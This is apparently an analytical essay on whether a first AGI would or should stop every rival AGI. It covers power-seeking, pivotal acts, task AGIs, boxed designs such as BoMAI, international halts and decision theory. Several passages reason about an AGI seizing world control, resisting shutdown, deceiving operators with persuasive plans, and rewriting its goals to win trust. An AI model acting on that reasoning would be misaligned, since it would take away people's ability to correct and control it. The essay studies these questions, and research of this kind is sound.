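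This problem mostly disappears when an agent can get close to absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No expected-utility maximizer can do better than that, whatever its goals. Tarsney therefore finds instrumental convergence more predictive for agents with a good chance of near-absolute power than for agents in a world like today's, where even the most powerful people have nothing like it. If premise 2 is true, Cohen's first AGI has such a chance. It might still have little reason to seek more power if its prospects were already very good without it, or if seeking it had major drawbacks.

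An AGI could seek power for itself without taking any from others. In Tarsney's example, friends ordering pizza are all so deferential that any one of them could decide the toppings by making a suggestion. Each has absolute power over the pizza without reducing anyone else's. Gaining power becomes at least partly competitive when agents want different things and won't defer to each other. Tarsney leaves open exactly when an agent in that situation would have reason to disempower the rest. In Cohen's argument, however, a challenger by definition reduces the first AGI's power.

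Thorstad (2026) objects in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that even agents that pursue power may pursue only a moderate amount. Most people want money, but few would rob a bank even if they could get away with it, because they also care about fairness and other people. Hardly anyone seeks permanent control over humanity, partly because most people find the prospect unappealing. Thorstad argues that neither the informal arguments nor the best-known mathematical theorems show that AIs would seek power to a catastrophic degree.

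Thorstad criticizes the prediction that AI will permanently disempower humanity. Cohen's prediction is more modest in one respect, because a gatekeeper could stop other AGIs and leave people in charge of nearly everything else. The bank example is still relevant, because an AGI that found rivals inconvenient might refuse to use some of the methods needed to stop all of them, such as spying on every laboratory in the world. An agent with a single open-ended goal and no other concerns would have no such scruples. Instrumental convergence is therefore good evidence about that kind of agent, but much weaker evidence about one with many values.

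Thorstad also doubts that advanced AIs would be so single-minded. The usual fear is that an AI told to cure cancer as fast as possible might give everyone tumors to test treatments. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, whether it would do this if it were a superintelligence with that goal. It answered no, explaining that its goal would be to save lives without causing unnecessary harm. This is evidence that language models can understand the limits people leave unstated, but a model that can explain those limits may still not follow them.

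### What existing systems show

Researchers have already found AI systems that pursued the wrong goal. Thorstad describes an agent that was trained to open chests with keys but also came to value collecting keys. Where keys were plentiful, it gathered them and ignored the chests. Another agent, trained to harvest trees where they were plentiful, learned to chop as fast as possible and caused deforestation in new environments. Thorstad accepts that such errors may arise in advanced AIs and go unnoticed, but expects them to become rarer and narrower as systems grow more capable and train in a wider range of environments.

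The first agent shows that an AI can come to pursue a useful means for its own sake, and an AI could come to pursue power the same way. But Thorstad argues that no such example comes close to the error that would make an AI seek control over humanity, and that many involve very simple systems. Neither agent had any chance of near-absolute power, so the two cases provide little evidence about the situation in which Tarsney expects power to be most tempting.

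### Bargaining with a rival

An AGI might also make a deal with a rival. Suppose the first AGI has a 90% chance of winning a war against the second, and the war would destroy 20% of all resources. If the winner takes everything that is left, the first AGI can expect 0.9 × 0.8, or 72%, of the original resources, and the second can expect 0.1 × 0.8, or 8%. If both value resources in proportion to their quantity, any peaceful division that gives the first AGI between 72% and 92% is better for both than war.

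Each side would still have to trust the other to keep the deal. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) suggest in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* that an AGI could make its promises credible by changing what it wants. In their example, an AGI promises to reward Alice if she treats it well. Alice can foresee that once she has done so, the AGI will have no further reason to reward her. But she can trust it if it visibly rewrites its utility function so that it would hate to break the promise. Two AGIs could go further and merge, for instance by both adopting a goal that gives 80% of the weight to what one wanted and 20% to what the other wanted. This works only if each can see that the other has really changed.

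The first AGI would usually do better to prevent the rival from existing. If shutting down the other project early uses 1% of all resources, the first AGI keeps 99%, which is more than the 92% it could get from the most favorable deal. A rival that nobody has built yet cannot bargain, although a government with nuclear weapons might bargain on its behalf. Bargaining is therefore likely mainly when the first AGI's control is incomplete or when preventing the rival would take a large share of resources. Miller and colleagues similarly expect an AGI that quickly becomes the most powerful agent to keep its original goals.

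If the two AGIs make a deal, Cohen's prediction will have failed, because the second AGI will have won concessions. The result might still be good for people if both AGIs are friendly. But Yudkowsky's warning about CDT would be relevant, since it concerned how the gains from a deal would be shared.

### What an aligned AGI would allow itself to do

Cohen's opening claim was about an aligned AGI, which would not stop challengers just to get more resources. It would still have a strong reason to stop unaligned challengers, since they could kill everyone, but a much weaker reason to stop friendly ones.

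How far the AGI went to stop challengers would depend on whom or what it was aligned with. If it followed a government's orders, many of Bostrom's reasons for human restraint would apply again. A president unwilling to bomb foreign laboratories might also be unwilling to have an AGI sabotage them, and the officials who passed on the order might object. The AGI could point out the danger, but it would not act without permission.

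An aligned AGI that acted on its own understanding of what people value would have to weigh the danger from challengers against the harm done by preventing them. Perfect prevention might require watching every computer and every conversation among engineers. An AGI that cared about privacy and freedom might accept a small risk of a challenger instead. This makes premise 3 less certain for an aligned AGI than for a ruthless one with an open-ended goal. Cohen could reply that an aligned AGI would take such a risk only if it were worth taking. That may be so, but it gives us a reason to trust the AGI's judgment, as Cohen did at the start, without supporting the claim that challengers would never appear.

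### What "ever" requires

If the AGI has to prevent challengers forever, any constant risk above zero is too high, because it adds up over time. For example, if the chance that a challenger appears is 0.1% each year, the chance of having none is about 90% over a century, 37% over a thousand years, and 0.005% over ten thousand years.

The AGI could still succeed if the risk of a challenger kept falling fast enough. If the risk were 1% in the first century and halved in every century after that, the chance that no challenger ever appeared would be about 98%. The AGI's control could therefore be imperfect at the start, but it would have to keep improving. This is plausible for an agent with a large lead, which Bostrom noted could use its superior technology to keep others from catching up, especially in the areas most important to its security.

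One difficulty in stopping every challenger is finding secret projects. If software efficiency kept doubling every six months for ten years, a project could get the same result with about a millionth of the hardware, and work that once filled a huge data center might fit in a small room. Bostrom adds that wider use of cryptography could make some kinds of centralized control harder.

However, the AGI would also be improving, so a challenger that wanted to defeat it would have to match its abilities at that time. The AGI could also restrict the supply of chips and the research that makes small projects possible. Challengers that do not need to match it would be harder to stop, such as a much weaker AI that could threaten an epidemic. An aligned AGI would care about the victims, so it would have to watch for far smaller projects than a ruthless one would.

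*AGI and Lock-In* (Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, 2022) gives the most detailed case that control could last. "Lock-in" means that some feature of the world becomes fixed for an extremely long time. Human institutions drift from their original aims partly because their members die and their successors understand those aims differently, but AGIs would not have to die. An institution run by AGIs could store an exact description of its values in many places, use error correction to repair damaged copies, and restart an early version of an AGI to ask whether a later decision was faithful to those values.

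"AGI and Lock-In" concludes that an AGI-based institution could pursue almost any set of values for at least millions of years, and plausibly trillions, if it had enough power to defend itself against outside threats. This is a claim about what would be technically possible. It does not show that the first AGI would choose to build such an institution, or that it would have the technology ready before its first challenger appeared.

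### Whether its goals would stay fixed

An exact record of a goal is useful only if the AGI continues to follow it. Gallow agrees with Bostrom that random desires usually favor their own preservation, but the effect can be modest. Suppose an agent with random desires can either keep them and then choose between two prizes, or change them in a way that will make it take the first prize. It changes them only if it currently prefers getting the first prize with changed desires to getting either prize with its desires unchanged. If each of these three outcomes is equally likely to be the best by its current desires, it changes them a third of the time. An AGI that cared only about the prizes would never gain by changing, so its goals should be more stable.

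The philosophers Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler make a stronger objection in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*. They argue that instrumental rationality alone does not require agents to preserve their goals, because an agent that abandons its goal is never irrational about means and ends. Before the change, it has not yet failed to achieve its goal, and afterwards the goal it fails to achieve is no longer its own.

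A critic answered with the case of Marian, who wants to paint a wall blue. The job takes two days, and she knows she will lose interest overnight unless she presses a "goal preserve" button on the first day. She does not press it, and nobody finishes the wall. The critic argues that Marian is irrational when she decides not to press the button, because she still wants a blue wall and is choosing something that will prevent it. Southan and colleagues reply to this kind of objection that the usual duty to secure the means to one's goal does not apply when the means is the goal itself.

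The critic's answer is more convincing for the kind of AGI Cohen had in mind. The disagreement depends largely on whether an agent judges the future by the goal it has now or the one it will have then. An agent that wants paperclips and judges by its present goal will keep that goal, because it can see that giving it up would lead to fewer paperclips. An agent that judges by its future goals would have reason to adopt one that is very easy to achieve, and would probably not remain dangerous for long. One of the paper's writers granted in discussion that preserving a goal is usually instrumentally rational. The paper claims only that rationality does not guarantee that AIs will keep their goals.

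An AGI's goals may also change before it becomes dominant. Miller and colleagues imagine a weak AGI that wants only paperclips and fears that its programmers will switch it off. It changes its goals to include their welfare because it expects that they wouldn't believe a mere promise. When it later becomes powerful enough to turn everyone into paperclips, it no longer wants to. Similarly, an early AGI might win the trust of foreign governments by making itself value their right to build their own AGIs. It would then become dominant without the motive that premise 3 requires.

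### Copies, successors and distant colonies

An AGI's own descendants could also become challengers. Cohen wrote that nothing able to challenge the first AGI would ever get made, and this includes anything the AGI makes itself.

The danger from copies depends partly on whether the AGI's goal refers to the AGI itself. If the goal is for there to be as many paperclips as possible, an exact copy has the same goal and no reason to take power from the original. If the AGI's goal is to be in control itself, each copy will seek control for itself too, making them rivals from the start. Copies with the same impersonal goal may still disagree about how to achieve it if they have different evidence, although they could often settle this by sharing what they know. Bostrom's suggestion that an AI could avoid the internal conflicts of a human government therefore depends on the AI having an impersonal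 goal.

Self-improvement is riskier than copying, because a less capable system has to check a more capable one. Suppose each upgrade has a 0.1% chance of changing the AGI's goals without its noticing. After about 700 upgrades, there is an even chance that its goals have changed at least once. The AGI could reduce the risk of an upgraded version becoming a challenger by upgrading less often, or by keeping older versions running to watch the new ones. But if it improves too slowly, an outside project may catch up and challenge it.

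Distance makes supervision harder still. The nearest star beyond the Sun is about four light-years away, so an AGI on Earth would wait more than eight years for a reply from a colony there. A copy of the AGI there could redesign itself many times between messages. An AGI could avoid this danger by never leaving the solar system, but one with an open-ended goal would seek the resources of other stars. It could instead send colonists with goals they could not change, or systems too limited to build an AGI. Colonies that traveled far enough would eventually be unable to affect it, and so could not challenge it, but those close enough to return would have to stay loyal for as long as they existed.

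## Whether a bounded system could stop challengers

An unbounded AGI might be powerful enough to stop every challenger, but nobody yet knows how to make one safe, so Yudkowsky wanted the first AGI to be bounded. Under Cohen's edit, a bounded AGI, like an unbounded one, counts as an existential win only if it can ensure that nobody ever builds a challenger. A bounded AGI may be unable to do this, but it may not need to.

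### One decisive task

Yudkowsky's plan starts with a task-directed AGI. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* defines this as an AGI that follows a series of human orders, each a task it can finish. Bostrom calls such a system a "genie" and contrasts it with a "sovereign", which pursues long-term goals on its own initiative. An AGI that acted on humanity's extrapolated volition would be a sovereign.

The builders would use the task AGI for a "pivotal act". Arbital's *Pivotal act* defines this as an action that makes a large positive difference a billion years later, and notes that researchers now use the term for events that settle a win or make one much more likely. Yudkowsky's usual example is destroying all the world's GPUs, the chips that developers use to train AI. He does not recommend this, but in *AGI ruin* (2022) he offers it as a slight overestimate of the power an AGI would need to stop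 anyone else from destroying the world six months or three years later. Once the danger had passed, people could take their time over harder problems, such as what a sovereign should want.

Arbital compares AI development to dealing cards from a deck in which red aces are good superintelligences and black aces are bad ones. The game ends when an ace appears. A card that raised the share of red aces from 10% to 90% would be pivotal, but one that raised it from 50% to 51% would not. Curing cancer and proving the Riemann hypothesis are not pivotal either, because they leave the alignment problem unchanged.

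Two of Arbital's examples of pivotal acts fall short of Cohen's standard. One is preventing the origin of all hostile superintelligences, though "in the nice case" only temporarily. In the other, which does not stop anyone directly, a limited AGI scans the brains of fifty researchers and runs the copies at 10,000 times normal speed to work on alignment. In the three months before Yudkowsky's second AGI arrives, each copy would have 2,500 years to think.

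### Why a task AGI might be easier to align

Arbital gives several reasons to expect a task AGI to be easier to align than a sovereign. It can ask its users what they mean when an order is ambiguous. It needs only enough power for its tasks, whereas a sovereign would presumably improve itself as much as it could. Its makers have to describe only a safe way to do each task, such as curing cancer without killing patients, rather than everything people value. Even so, Arbital suggests this might only reduce the problem from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult".

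The users of a task AGI would also be tempted to misuse it for as long as it takes their orders, whereas the makers of a sovereign would face that temptation mainly while building it. People who controlled an AGI able to shut down every rival project could use it to rule the world.

The alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy suspects that a sovereign may be easier to align than a bounded system. Kosoy argues that an agent's utility function is a natural concept that should have a fairly short mathematical description, so an AI might be able to identify what people want by treating them as agents. An order to put a strawberry on a plate without undesirable side effects is more complex than it sounds, because the phrase "undesirable side effects" hides a lot of complexity.

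Yudkowsky replied that teaching an AI what people want would be much harder. Developers would have to gather their data while the AI was still weak enough to be safe, then rely on that data in unfamiliar situations once the AI was dangerous. They would also depend on human judges, whom an AI can fool. Another defender of the plan conceded that a task AGI might be harder to align in principle, but thought nobody could get a sovereign working within a few months or years of learning how to build AGI. This reply is strong if a second AGI will arrive that soon, but it helps Yudkowsky's plan only if people can align a task AGI in the same short time.

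Human supervision also slows an AGI down. In a discussion on the Arbital page, Christiano argued that an AGI that needs a person for every medium-term decision would soon become impractical. He suggested an AGI that consults a person only occasionally and otherwise predicts what instruction the person would give. He thought most wrong predictions would be harmless, because even a crude model of people would show that they do not order their own deaths. Yudkowsky answered that the AGI might find a deadly plan that a person would approve by mistake. If Yudkowsky is right, the task AGI has to keep consulting people, which could make it too slow to stop a rival that does not.

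### What the limits take away

Suppose people order a task AGI to prevent every other project from building an AGI for ten years. The limits that make the AGI safer also seem to remove what it needs for this task:

| Limit on the AGI | Danger it reduces | What stopping every rival seems to require |
|---|---|---|
| Plans only a short time ahead | Schemes that take years | Prevention for ten years |
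| Does not model people in detail | Manipulation of its users | Predicting how developers and governments will respond |
| Thinks only about a small region | Seizing resources elsewhere | Finding projects anywhere in the world |
| Cannot modify itself | Removal of the other limits | Keeping up with rivals that improve |

In *AGI ruin*, Yudkowsky himself argues that there is no "pivotal weak act", an act that would stop every other AGI but that an AGI too weak to be dangerous could carry out. He reasons that if such an act were easy enough, people could do it now without an AGI. He also doubts that designers can give a general intelligence only the abilities they want. He adds that the AGI could not learn to carry out the act by trial and error, because people would notice a failed attempt to destroy the world's GPUs.

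Yudkowsky is also pessimistic about making an AGI corrigible, meaning willing to let people correct it or switch it off. An AGI usually cannot complete its task if someone switches it off, so it has a reason to resist. MIRI tried and failed to find a formula for an agent that would allow a shutdown without trying to cause one. In 2022, Yudkowsky still thought a corrigible AGI was more workable than a sovereign, but he did not expect either to work.

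In arguing against weak acts, he assumes that AI development continues because people are unable to stop it. But part of the obstacle is a lack of will. A government that wanted to could close the large data centers on its territory without an AGI's help. A limited AGI might therefore help a great deal by making cooperation between governments easier, even if it could not defeat anyone.

Another approach is to use the AGI only for engineering. Under one proposal, it would think only about a few cubic feet of space, or about structures smaller than ten micrometers, while it builds something like a better brain scanner. An AGI that never thinks about its users is unlikely to plan to deceive them. A critic objected that it could still do terrible damage by accident, for example by producing as much waste heat as a nuclear bomb. The proposer answered that the AGI should be only slightly superhuman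 and could work at an isolated site. Accidental side effects would also be easier to anticipate than deliberate attacks.

This arrangement seems more promising than asking one limited AGI to police the world. But people would still have to turn the new device into protection from every other AGI project, and they might have only three months to do it.

### An AGI with no ambitions outside a room

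*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes a bounded design, an AGI that eventually has no reason to seek power in the outside world. Its lead author is almost certainly the Cohen of the 2018 exchange. The acknowledgments include Wei Dai, and the lead author has also written an essay that discusses Son-of-CDT and argues for building an aligned AI that follows CDT.

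The design responds to a problem with reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns to choose actions that earn it a high reward. The agent's makers intend it to earn the reward by doing its task, but an agent that could take over the world would get more reward by seizing control of the reward itself and removing every intelligent threat to its position. Cohen predicted something close to this in 2018 for an unbounded first AGI.

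The proposed agent, called BoMAI, runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and gives it rewards between 0 and 1. When the operator asks to leave, the episode ends before the door opens, and the agent gets zero for any remaining steps. If an episode has m steps, the agent maximizes only the expected value of

r₁ + r₂ + … + rₘ

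where each r is the reward for one step of the current episode. Nothing it causes outside can increase this sum, because the rewards are final before the door opens.

The agent also has to believe that events outside the room can't affect its current reward. It might instead suspect that its reward is whatever number the computer has stored, and try to trick the operator into starting a process outside that would later change that number. Cohen and colleagues address this by giving the agent less initial confidence in theories that use more memory during an episode. A theory that uses ℓ units of memory gets a starting weight proportional to β^ℓ, where β is between 0 and 1. If β is 1/2, ten extra units divide the weight by 1,024. A theory in which outside events affect the current reward has to represent those events as well as the room, so it should need more memory.

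The agent learns partly by handing whole episodes to a human mentor, which it does more often when it expects to learn more. Cohen and colleagues prove that it eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor and needs the mentor less and less. They also prove that the probability that it eventually becomes and remains unambitious approaches 1 as β approaches 0.

These results depend on strong assumptions. The true description of the world must be among the theories the agent considers, which makes the design far too demanding for any real computer. The proof of unambitiousness also assumes that accurate theories of the dangerous kind need more memory than the truth. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021) offers some empirical support for this assumption. But the theorem only covers what the agent does eventually. For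 the period before that, Cohen and colleagues have only an informal argument that the agent would soon learn that opening the door ends its rewards, long before it understood the outside world well enough to make dangerous plans.

Even if Cohen's BoMAI worked perfectly, it would not stop challengers by itself, because its design removes any incentive to influence what happens after the episode. That incentive is what would make an unbounded AGI eliminate its rivals.

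An operator could still ask a bounded system for a plan to stop challengers. But the operator would have to reward the plan before anyone tried it, so the agent would aim to make the plan convincing, whether or not it would work. Cohen and colleagues suggest asking in later episodes for the best arguments against each proposal, so that the operators gradually become better judges. They point out that deception by an unambitious AI leaves people free to try again. Trying again is reasonable for medical research, but a rival AGI three months away may leave little time for it.

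### AIs confined to one field or to answering questions

In *Bounded AI might be viable* (early 2025), Mateusz proposed limiting an AI's abilities rather than its goals. A "Bounded AI" would be very capable in one field but too weak in others to cause a catastrophe. Its makers would limit its effects inside and outside that field and make sure they could interrupt it. For example, an AI laboratory assistant would know enough chemistry to search for drugs, but too little about human psychology to manipulate people and too little about computers to copy itself elsewhere.

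Mateusz argued that this was feasible because AI abilities were uneven. For example, OpenAI's o1 could answer PhD-level questions but could not play tic-tac-toe well. Such gaps are a poor foundation for safety, since later models may close them. Mateusz did not assume the existing gaps would last, and asked how developers could deliberately create lasting ones.

The skills Mateusz wants to remove are also among the most useful for stopping rivals. An AI with no understanding of psychology could not persuade a government to close its laboratories, and one with limited computer skills would be bad at sabotage. The proposal relies instead on the possibility that developers might lose interest in building anything more dangerous if limited AIs provided most of the benefits of superintelligence. A commenter objected that many groups will eventually be able to build powerful unaligned AIs, and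 one of them will do it. Limited AIs might reduce the number of challengers, but could not by themselves prevent all of them.

Yoshua Bengio's proposed "Scientist AI" would have no goals. It would form theories to explain its observations and answer questions by estimating probabilities. Its proposed uses include research and acting as a guardrail that blocks another AI's action if the probability of harm is too high. Bengio and Cohen worked on a related problem in their 2025 paper *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, listed in ML Anthology's *Cohen, Michael K*. A guardrail protects people only from AIs whose developers use it, so a developer that refused could still build a challenger unless a government required guardrails and could enforce the rule.

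Cohen has also suggested a design better suited to stopping rivals, using computer programs that only imitate how humans behave. Cohen asked whether people could use these programs to create a singleton, or at least achieve global coordination and "preventative policing". The programs could work much faster than people. They would understand people and could plan years ahead, as human police and diplomats do, but they might not be much more capable than the people they imitate. Many of them together might prevent anyone from building a superintelligence, but they would probably be much less useful once one existed.

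### When a limited task rewards control

A limited task does not guarantee limited methods. The broomstick needed only a few buckets to fill the cauldron, but it kept adding water to be more certain that the cauldron was full. Preventing rivals is a worse case because control of the world would raise the chance of success by much more than another bucket raises the chance that the cauldron is full.

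Suppose an AGI has to prevent any rival from appearing for ten years, and has these options:

| Plan | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| Monitor chip factories and large data centers | 90% |
| Also control the major countries' power grids | 97% |
| Take control of the world | 99.9% |

An agent that maximizes its chance of success takes control of the world. A satisficer that accepts any plan with at least a 95% chance of success cannot choose monitoring alone, and its rule gives it no reason to prefer the power grids to a takeover. If its makers lower the threshold to 85%, it may choose monitoring, in which case they have to accept a 10% chance of failure, but the other two plans also pass. In this example, the more certainty people demand, the more control the AGI needs. Cohen's standard of no challenger ever is stricter because it also removes the ten-year limit.

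Researchers have looked for ways to make an AGI try less hard or change less of the world. "Mild optimization" aims for an AGI that, when asked for one pink car, paints one car pink and doesn't then use every available means to make success more certain. Another approach penalizes side effects. A strict penalty would rule out the pivotal act, because shutting down every rival AI project is an enormous change. A weaker penalty might let the AGI make large changes if it told people about them first. That works only if people can understand the consequences, and *AGI ruin* argues that they could not fully check a plan they were unable to make themselves.

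A more limited order might be to disable a particular list of data centers by Friday. The AGI would have no reason to control the world after Friday, although it might still use extreme methods before then. But it would also do nothing if somebody built a new data center on Saturday, so people would have to take over prevention.

### Objections to planning a pivotal act

In *Pivotal act intentions*, AI safety researcher Andrew Critch criticizes the view that the best or only way to reduce existential risk is for a team with an aligned AGI to forcibly, though perhaps nonviolently, shut down all other AGI projects. He considers the arguments for this view flawed and thinks that holding it harms an organization. He adds that successful AI labs do not seem to hold it.

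Such a plan could backfire. If a company intends to disable its competitors, those competitors have a reason to hurry, hide their work or sabotage the company first, and governments have a reason to seize its AGI. The company might also struggle to recruit people who do not want to help a private firm use force against everybody else. These problems begin as soon as others suspect the plan, perhaps years before the company has an AGI.

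Yudkowsky replies that doing nothing would be worse. *AGI ruin* predicts that two years after the leader becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well. If that is right, somebody has to stop them, but it need not be the company that builds the first AGI. That company could show governments the danger and let them enforce a common rule, which would give competitors less reason to fear the company. This might be too slow if the next AGI is only three months away, so the disagreement depends partly on how much warning people will have.

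A critic in *Pivotal acts means something specific* would drop the term "pivotal act". The critic says that it creates an artificial gap between pivotal acts and other useful ones, and encourages people to look for heroic solutions, although people mostly make complex systems safer in other ways. For example, ten separate measures that each reduced the danger by 10% would together reduce it by about 65%, although none would be pivotal alone. Arbital defends a strict definition because people can otherwise call almost any project important. For example, they could argue that a paper on unemployed truck drivers might slightly improve relations between countries, and so slightly reduce the chance of an AI arms race.

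Small measures can add up, and funders still need to know which ones are likely to matter. But the ten measures would leave 35% of the danger, and Yudkowsky expects the danger to return as more groups become able to build AGI. If he is right, small measures are enough only if they eventually stop the number of such groups from growing or make the new AGIs safe.

### A halt that people enforce

People could also try to prevent challengers without an AGI, by agreeing to an international halt and checking that every country obeys it. Yudkowsky was once very doubtful that this could work. In *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, he said that even a handful of major governments could not stop somebody else from building AGI three months or two years later, unless they were willing to start nuclear wars over it. *AGI ruin* similarly argues that if the most powerful developers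 all held back, they would only delay the danger unless hardware and software progress both stopped worldwide.

In *Time* magazine in 2023, Yudkowsky called for a halt to all large AI training runs and a limit, falling over time, on how much computing power anyone could use for training. He wrote that governments would have to be willing to bomb a data center that broke the rules, even at some risk of nuclear war. MIRI has since made winning support for an international halt one of its main aims. Yudkowsky's proposal was only partly a change of position, since he had always thought that prevention would take a willingness to use extreme force. He now hoped that governments would accept the use of such force.

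The falling limit partly answers the objection about software, but it would have to fall as fast as software became more efficient. It would eventually cover computers common in offices and homes, which inspectors could hardly monitor. A halt that restricted only hardware would therefore weaken over time. One that also slowed software research could last longer, but governments would find it harder to monitor that research than to count chips.

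Limited AIs could make a halt easier to enforce. Such a system could, for instance, search satellite images for hidden data centers without understanding politics or controlling weapons. People would decide how to act on its findings, so the AI would not need most of the abilities that make a gatekeeper AGI dangerous. Arbital counts a world government with strong monitoring of dangerous technologies as a borderline case of a pivotal event. That seems about right, because such a government would protect people only while it lasted and would not itself solve alignment.

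### Forever or long enough

Cohen's standard requires that no challenger ever appears. A weaker standard requires only that people stay safe for long enough to decide what to do next and build it well. Suppose there is a 2% chance each year that a halt fails and somebody builds a dangerous AGI. The chance of avoiding this for twenty years is about 67%, but for two hundred years it is less than 2%. So if people need twenty years to solve alignment, a halt that would almost certainly fail Cohen's standard may well meet the weaker one.

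Cohen's standard makes sense if "existential win" means the final outcome, because a temporary halt is not a win if humanity is destroyed as soon as it ends. But the first AGI can lead to a win without achieving it alone. Yudkowsky's task AGI could do its job and switch off, leaving people to build a second, better system. It would be strange to call the first system a failure for not doing the second one's work. Premise 4 is therefore too strict as a test of the first AGI, although it may be a fair test of the whole plan.

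Applying Cohen's standard to the first AGI would also remove much of the point of bounding it. To prevent challengers forever, the AGI would have to keep working forever or set up an institution that could replace it. Almost unlimited control would help it carry out such an endless task. Some bounded AGI might still manage it, for instance by helping people create a stable world government. But most designs proposed so far make the AGI safe by removing abilities or motives it would need for the job.

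Under the weaker standard, Cohen's edit also supports a weaker conclusion. If people know how to keep challengers away for twenty years, a bounded AGI may not need to withstand one during that time, whatever its decision theory. But this conclusion doesn't cover the AGI that people build afterwards, which may be unbounded and may have to deal with others. People would still have to choose a decision theory for that AGI, though they would have twenty more years to study the question.

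## What a causal decision theorist could lose to a logical one

Suppose the first AGI uses CDT and fails to prevent a challenger that uses LDT, so the two have to deal with each other. Yudkowsky thought the LDT agent could take everything, or at least nearly all the gains from trade. These are very different losses. In the earlier example of two AGIs that might fight a war, the first could expect to get 72% of all resources by fighting. If the challenger took nearly all the gains from peace, the first AGI would still have slightly more than 72%, because it could always fight instead.

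To take much more, the challenger would have to make the alternative to a deal worse, for instance by threatening to destroy something the first AGI cares about. An aligned AGI cares about billions of people, so it has a lot to lose from threats. How often it is threatened may depend on how others expect it to respond, and decision theories differ on how to respond to threats.

### What each theory tells an agent to maximize

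All three theories tell an agent to choose the option with the highest expected utility. They disagree about which probabilities to use. If a is an act, o is a possible outcome with utility U(o), and D is the agent's decision procedure, the agent maximizes one of these sums over all outcomes:

EDT: Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

CDT: Σ P(o | do(a)) × U(o)

LDT: Σ P(o if D outputs a) × U(o)

EDT uses ordinary conditional probability, which measures how likely an outcome is given that the agent does a. An EDT agent therefore chooses the act that would be the best news about how things go.

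Causal decision theory (CDT) treats an act as an intervention rather than as evidence about the world. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) describes the method. The agent draws its situation as a graph with arrows from causes to effects. To evaluate an act a, it cuts every arrow leading into its act, sets the act to a, and follows the arrows leading out. Anything the act doesn't affect stays the same, including any prediction already made about the act.

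An LDT agent instead supposes that its decision procedure has a certain output and adjusts everything that depends on that output, including its own act, the acts of any copies, and the predictions of anyone who has worked out what the procedure will do. In the best-known versions, functional decision theory (FDT) and updateless decision theory (UDT), the agent also chooses a policy, a rule that gives an act for each thing it might observe. It follows this rule even when a different act looks better after the observation.

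The LDT formula is less exact than the other two. If a program outputs "refuse", supposing that it outputs "accept" is like supposing that 7 is even, and it is unclear what else would then be true. Soares and Fallenstein, who favor this approach, acknowledge that no fully satisfactory account of such suppositions exists. They also find gaps in CDT, because it treats an act as a single point on a causal graph, while a real machine's act comes from many transistors. In simple games, however, it is usually clear what each theory recommends.

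### The twin prisoner's dilemma

In the twin prisoner's dilemma, an agent plays once against an exact copy of itself. Both are deterministic, both know they are identical, and they cannot communicate. Each cares only about its own payoff:

| | Copy cooperates | Copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 2 | 0 |
| Agent defects | 3 | 1 |

A CDT agent treats the copy's choice as fixed, because its own choice does not cause the copy's. If the copy cooperates with probability p, the agent expects 2p from cooperating and 3p + (1 − p), or 2p + 1, from defecting. Defecting is better by 1 whatever p is, so the agent and its copy both defect and get 1 each.

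An EDT agent treats its own cooperation as conclusive evidence that its copy cooperates too, so cooperating is worth 2, defecting is worth 1, and it cooperates. An LDT agent gets the same numbers by reasoning that both players run the same procedure, so if the procedure outputs "cooperate", both cooperate. Each agent gets 2, even though neither cares about its copy's payoff.

Many philosophers still think defecting is rational, because whatever the copy does, the agent gets 1 more by defecting. They argue that a CDT agent makes the best of the situation it is in, even if agents of another kind tend to be in better situations. This is a reasonable account of rational choice at a given moment, but someone about to build an agent that will face its copy should want one that cooperates.

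The copy does not have to be perfect. If the other player makes the same choice with probability q, an agent that takes this correlation into account expects 2q from cooperating and q + 3(1 − q) from defecting, so it should cooperate if q is above 3/4. Soares and Fallenstein point out that an AI's programmers might predict it with 90% accuracy. At that accuracy, cooperating is worth 1.8 and defecting 1.2.

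With many players, a much weaker connection can be enough. Oesterheld's *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* adapts a game from Douglas Hofstadter in which 20 people who think alike each choose between giving the other 19 players $2 each and taking $5 for themselves. If one player's cooperation makes each of the others d more likely to cooperate, that player can expect an extra 19 × $2 × d, or $38d, from them, which exceeds $5 once d is above about 13%.

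EDT and LDT agree in these games, but Soares and Fallenstein describe a blackmail case in which the two theories differ. An AI that trades stocks thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher who knows whether the scandal has happened and can predict the AI perfectly sends it a letter asking for $100 million. The researcher sends the letter only if there is no scandal and the AI will pay, or if there is a scandal and the AI will refuse.

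An EDT agent that receives the letter pays, because paying would be evidence that there is no scandal, and losing $100 million is better than losing $150 million. CDT and LDT agents refuse, since paying has no effect on the scandal. An agent that always pays such demands loses $100 million in the 99.6% of cases without a scandal and $150 million in the other 0.4%, or $100.2 million on average. One that always refuses loses $150 million only when there is a scandal, or $0.6 million on average. So LDT differs from EDT, and in this case CDT does as well as LDT.

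### Dividing ten dollars

Yudkowsky's claim about the gains from trade relies on the ultimatum game. A proposer suggests how to divide $10, and a responder accepts or refuses. If the responder refuses, neither gets anything.

A CDT responder accepts an offer of one cent because, by the time it chooses, refusing cannot improve the offer, and one cent is better than nothing. A proposer who predicts this offers one cent and keeps $9.99.

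A CDT agent does just as badly in the proposer's role if the responder is an LDT agent. The LDT responder considers which rule for accepting offers would earn it the most, given that the proposer will predict the rule and react to it. Suppose it decides to refuse anything under $9.99. The CDT proposer can then offer $9.99 and keep one cent, or offer less and keep nothing, so it offers $9.99. If the two agents play once in each role, the CDT agent gets two cents out of a total of $20.

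The CDT proposer gives in because it treats the responder's rule as a fixed fact. An LDT proposer might hold out for a better split, reasoning that a responder able to predict this would gain nothing from such a greedy rule. The exploitation works only if both agents are good predictors. A proposer that does not know about the rule may offer $5, which the responder would reject, leaving both with nothing. AGIs might be able to inspect each other's code, but each would also have good reasons to hide its code or show a false version.

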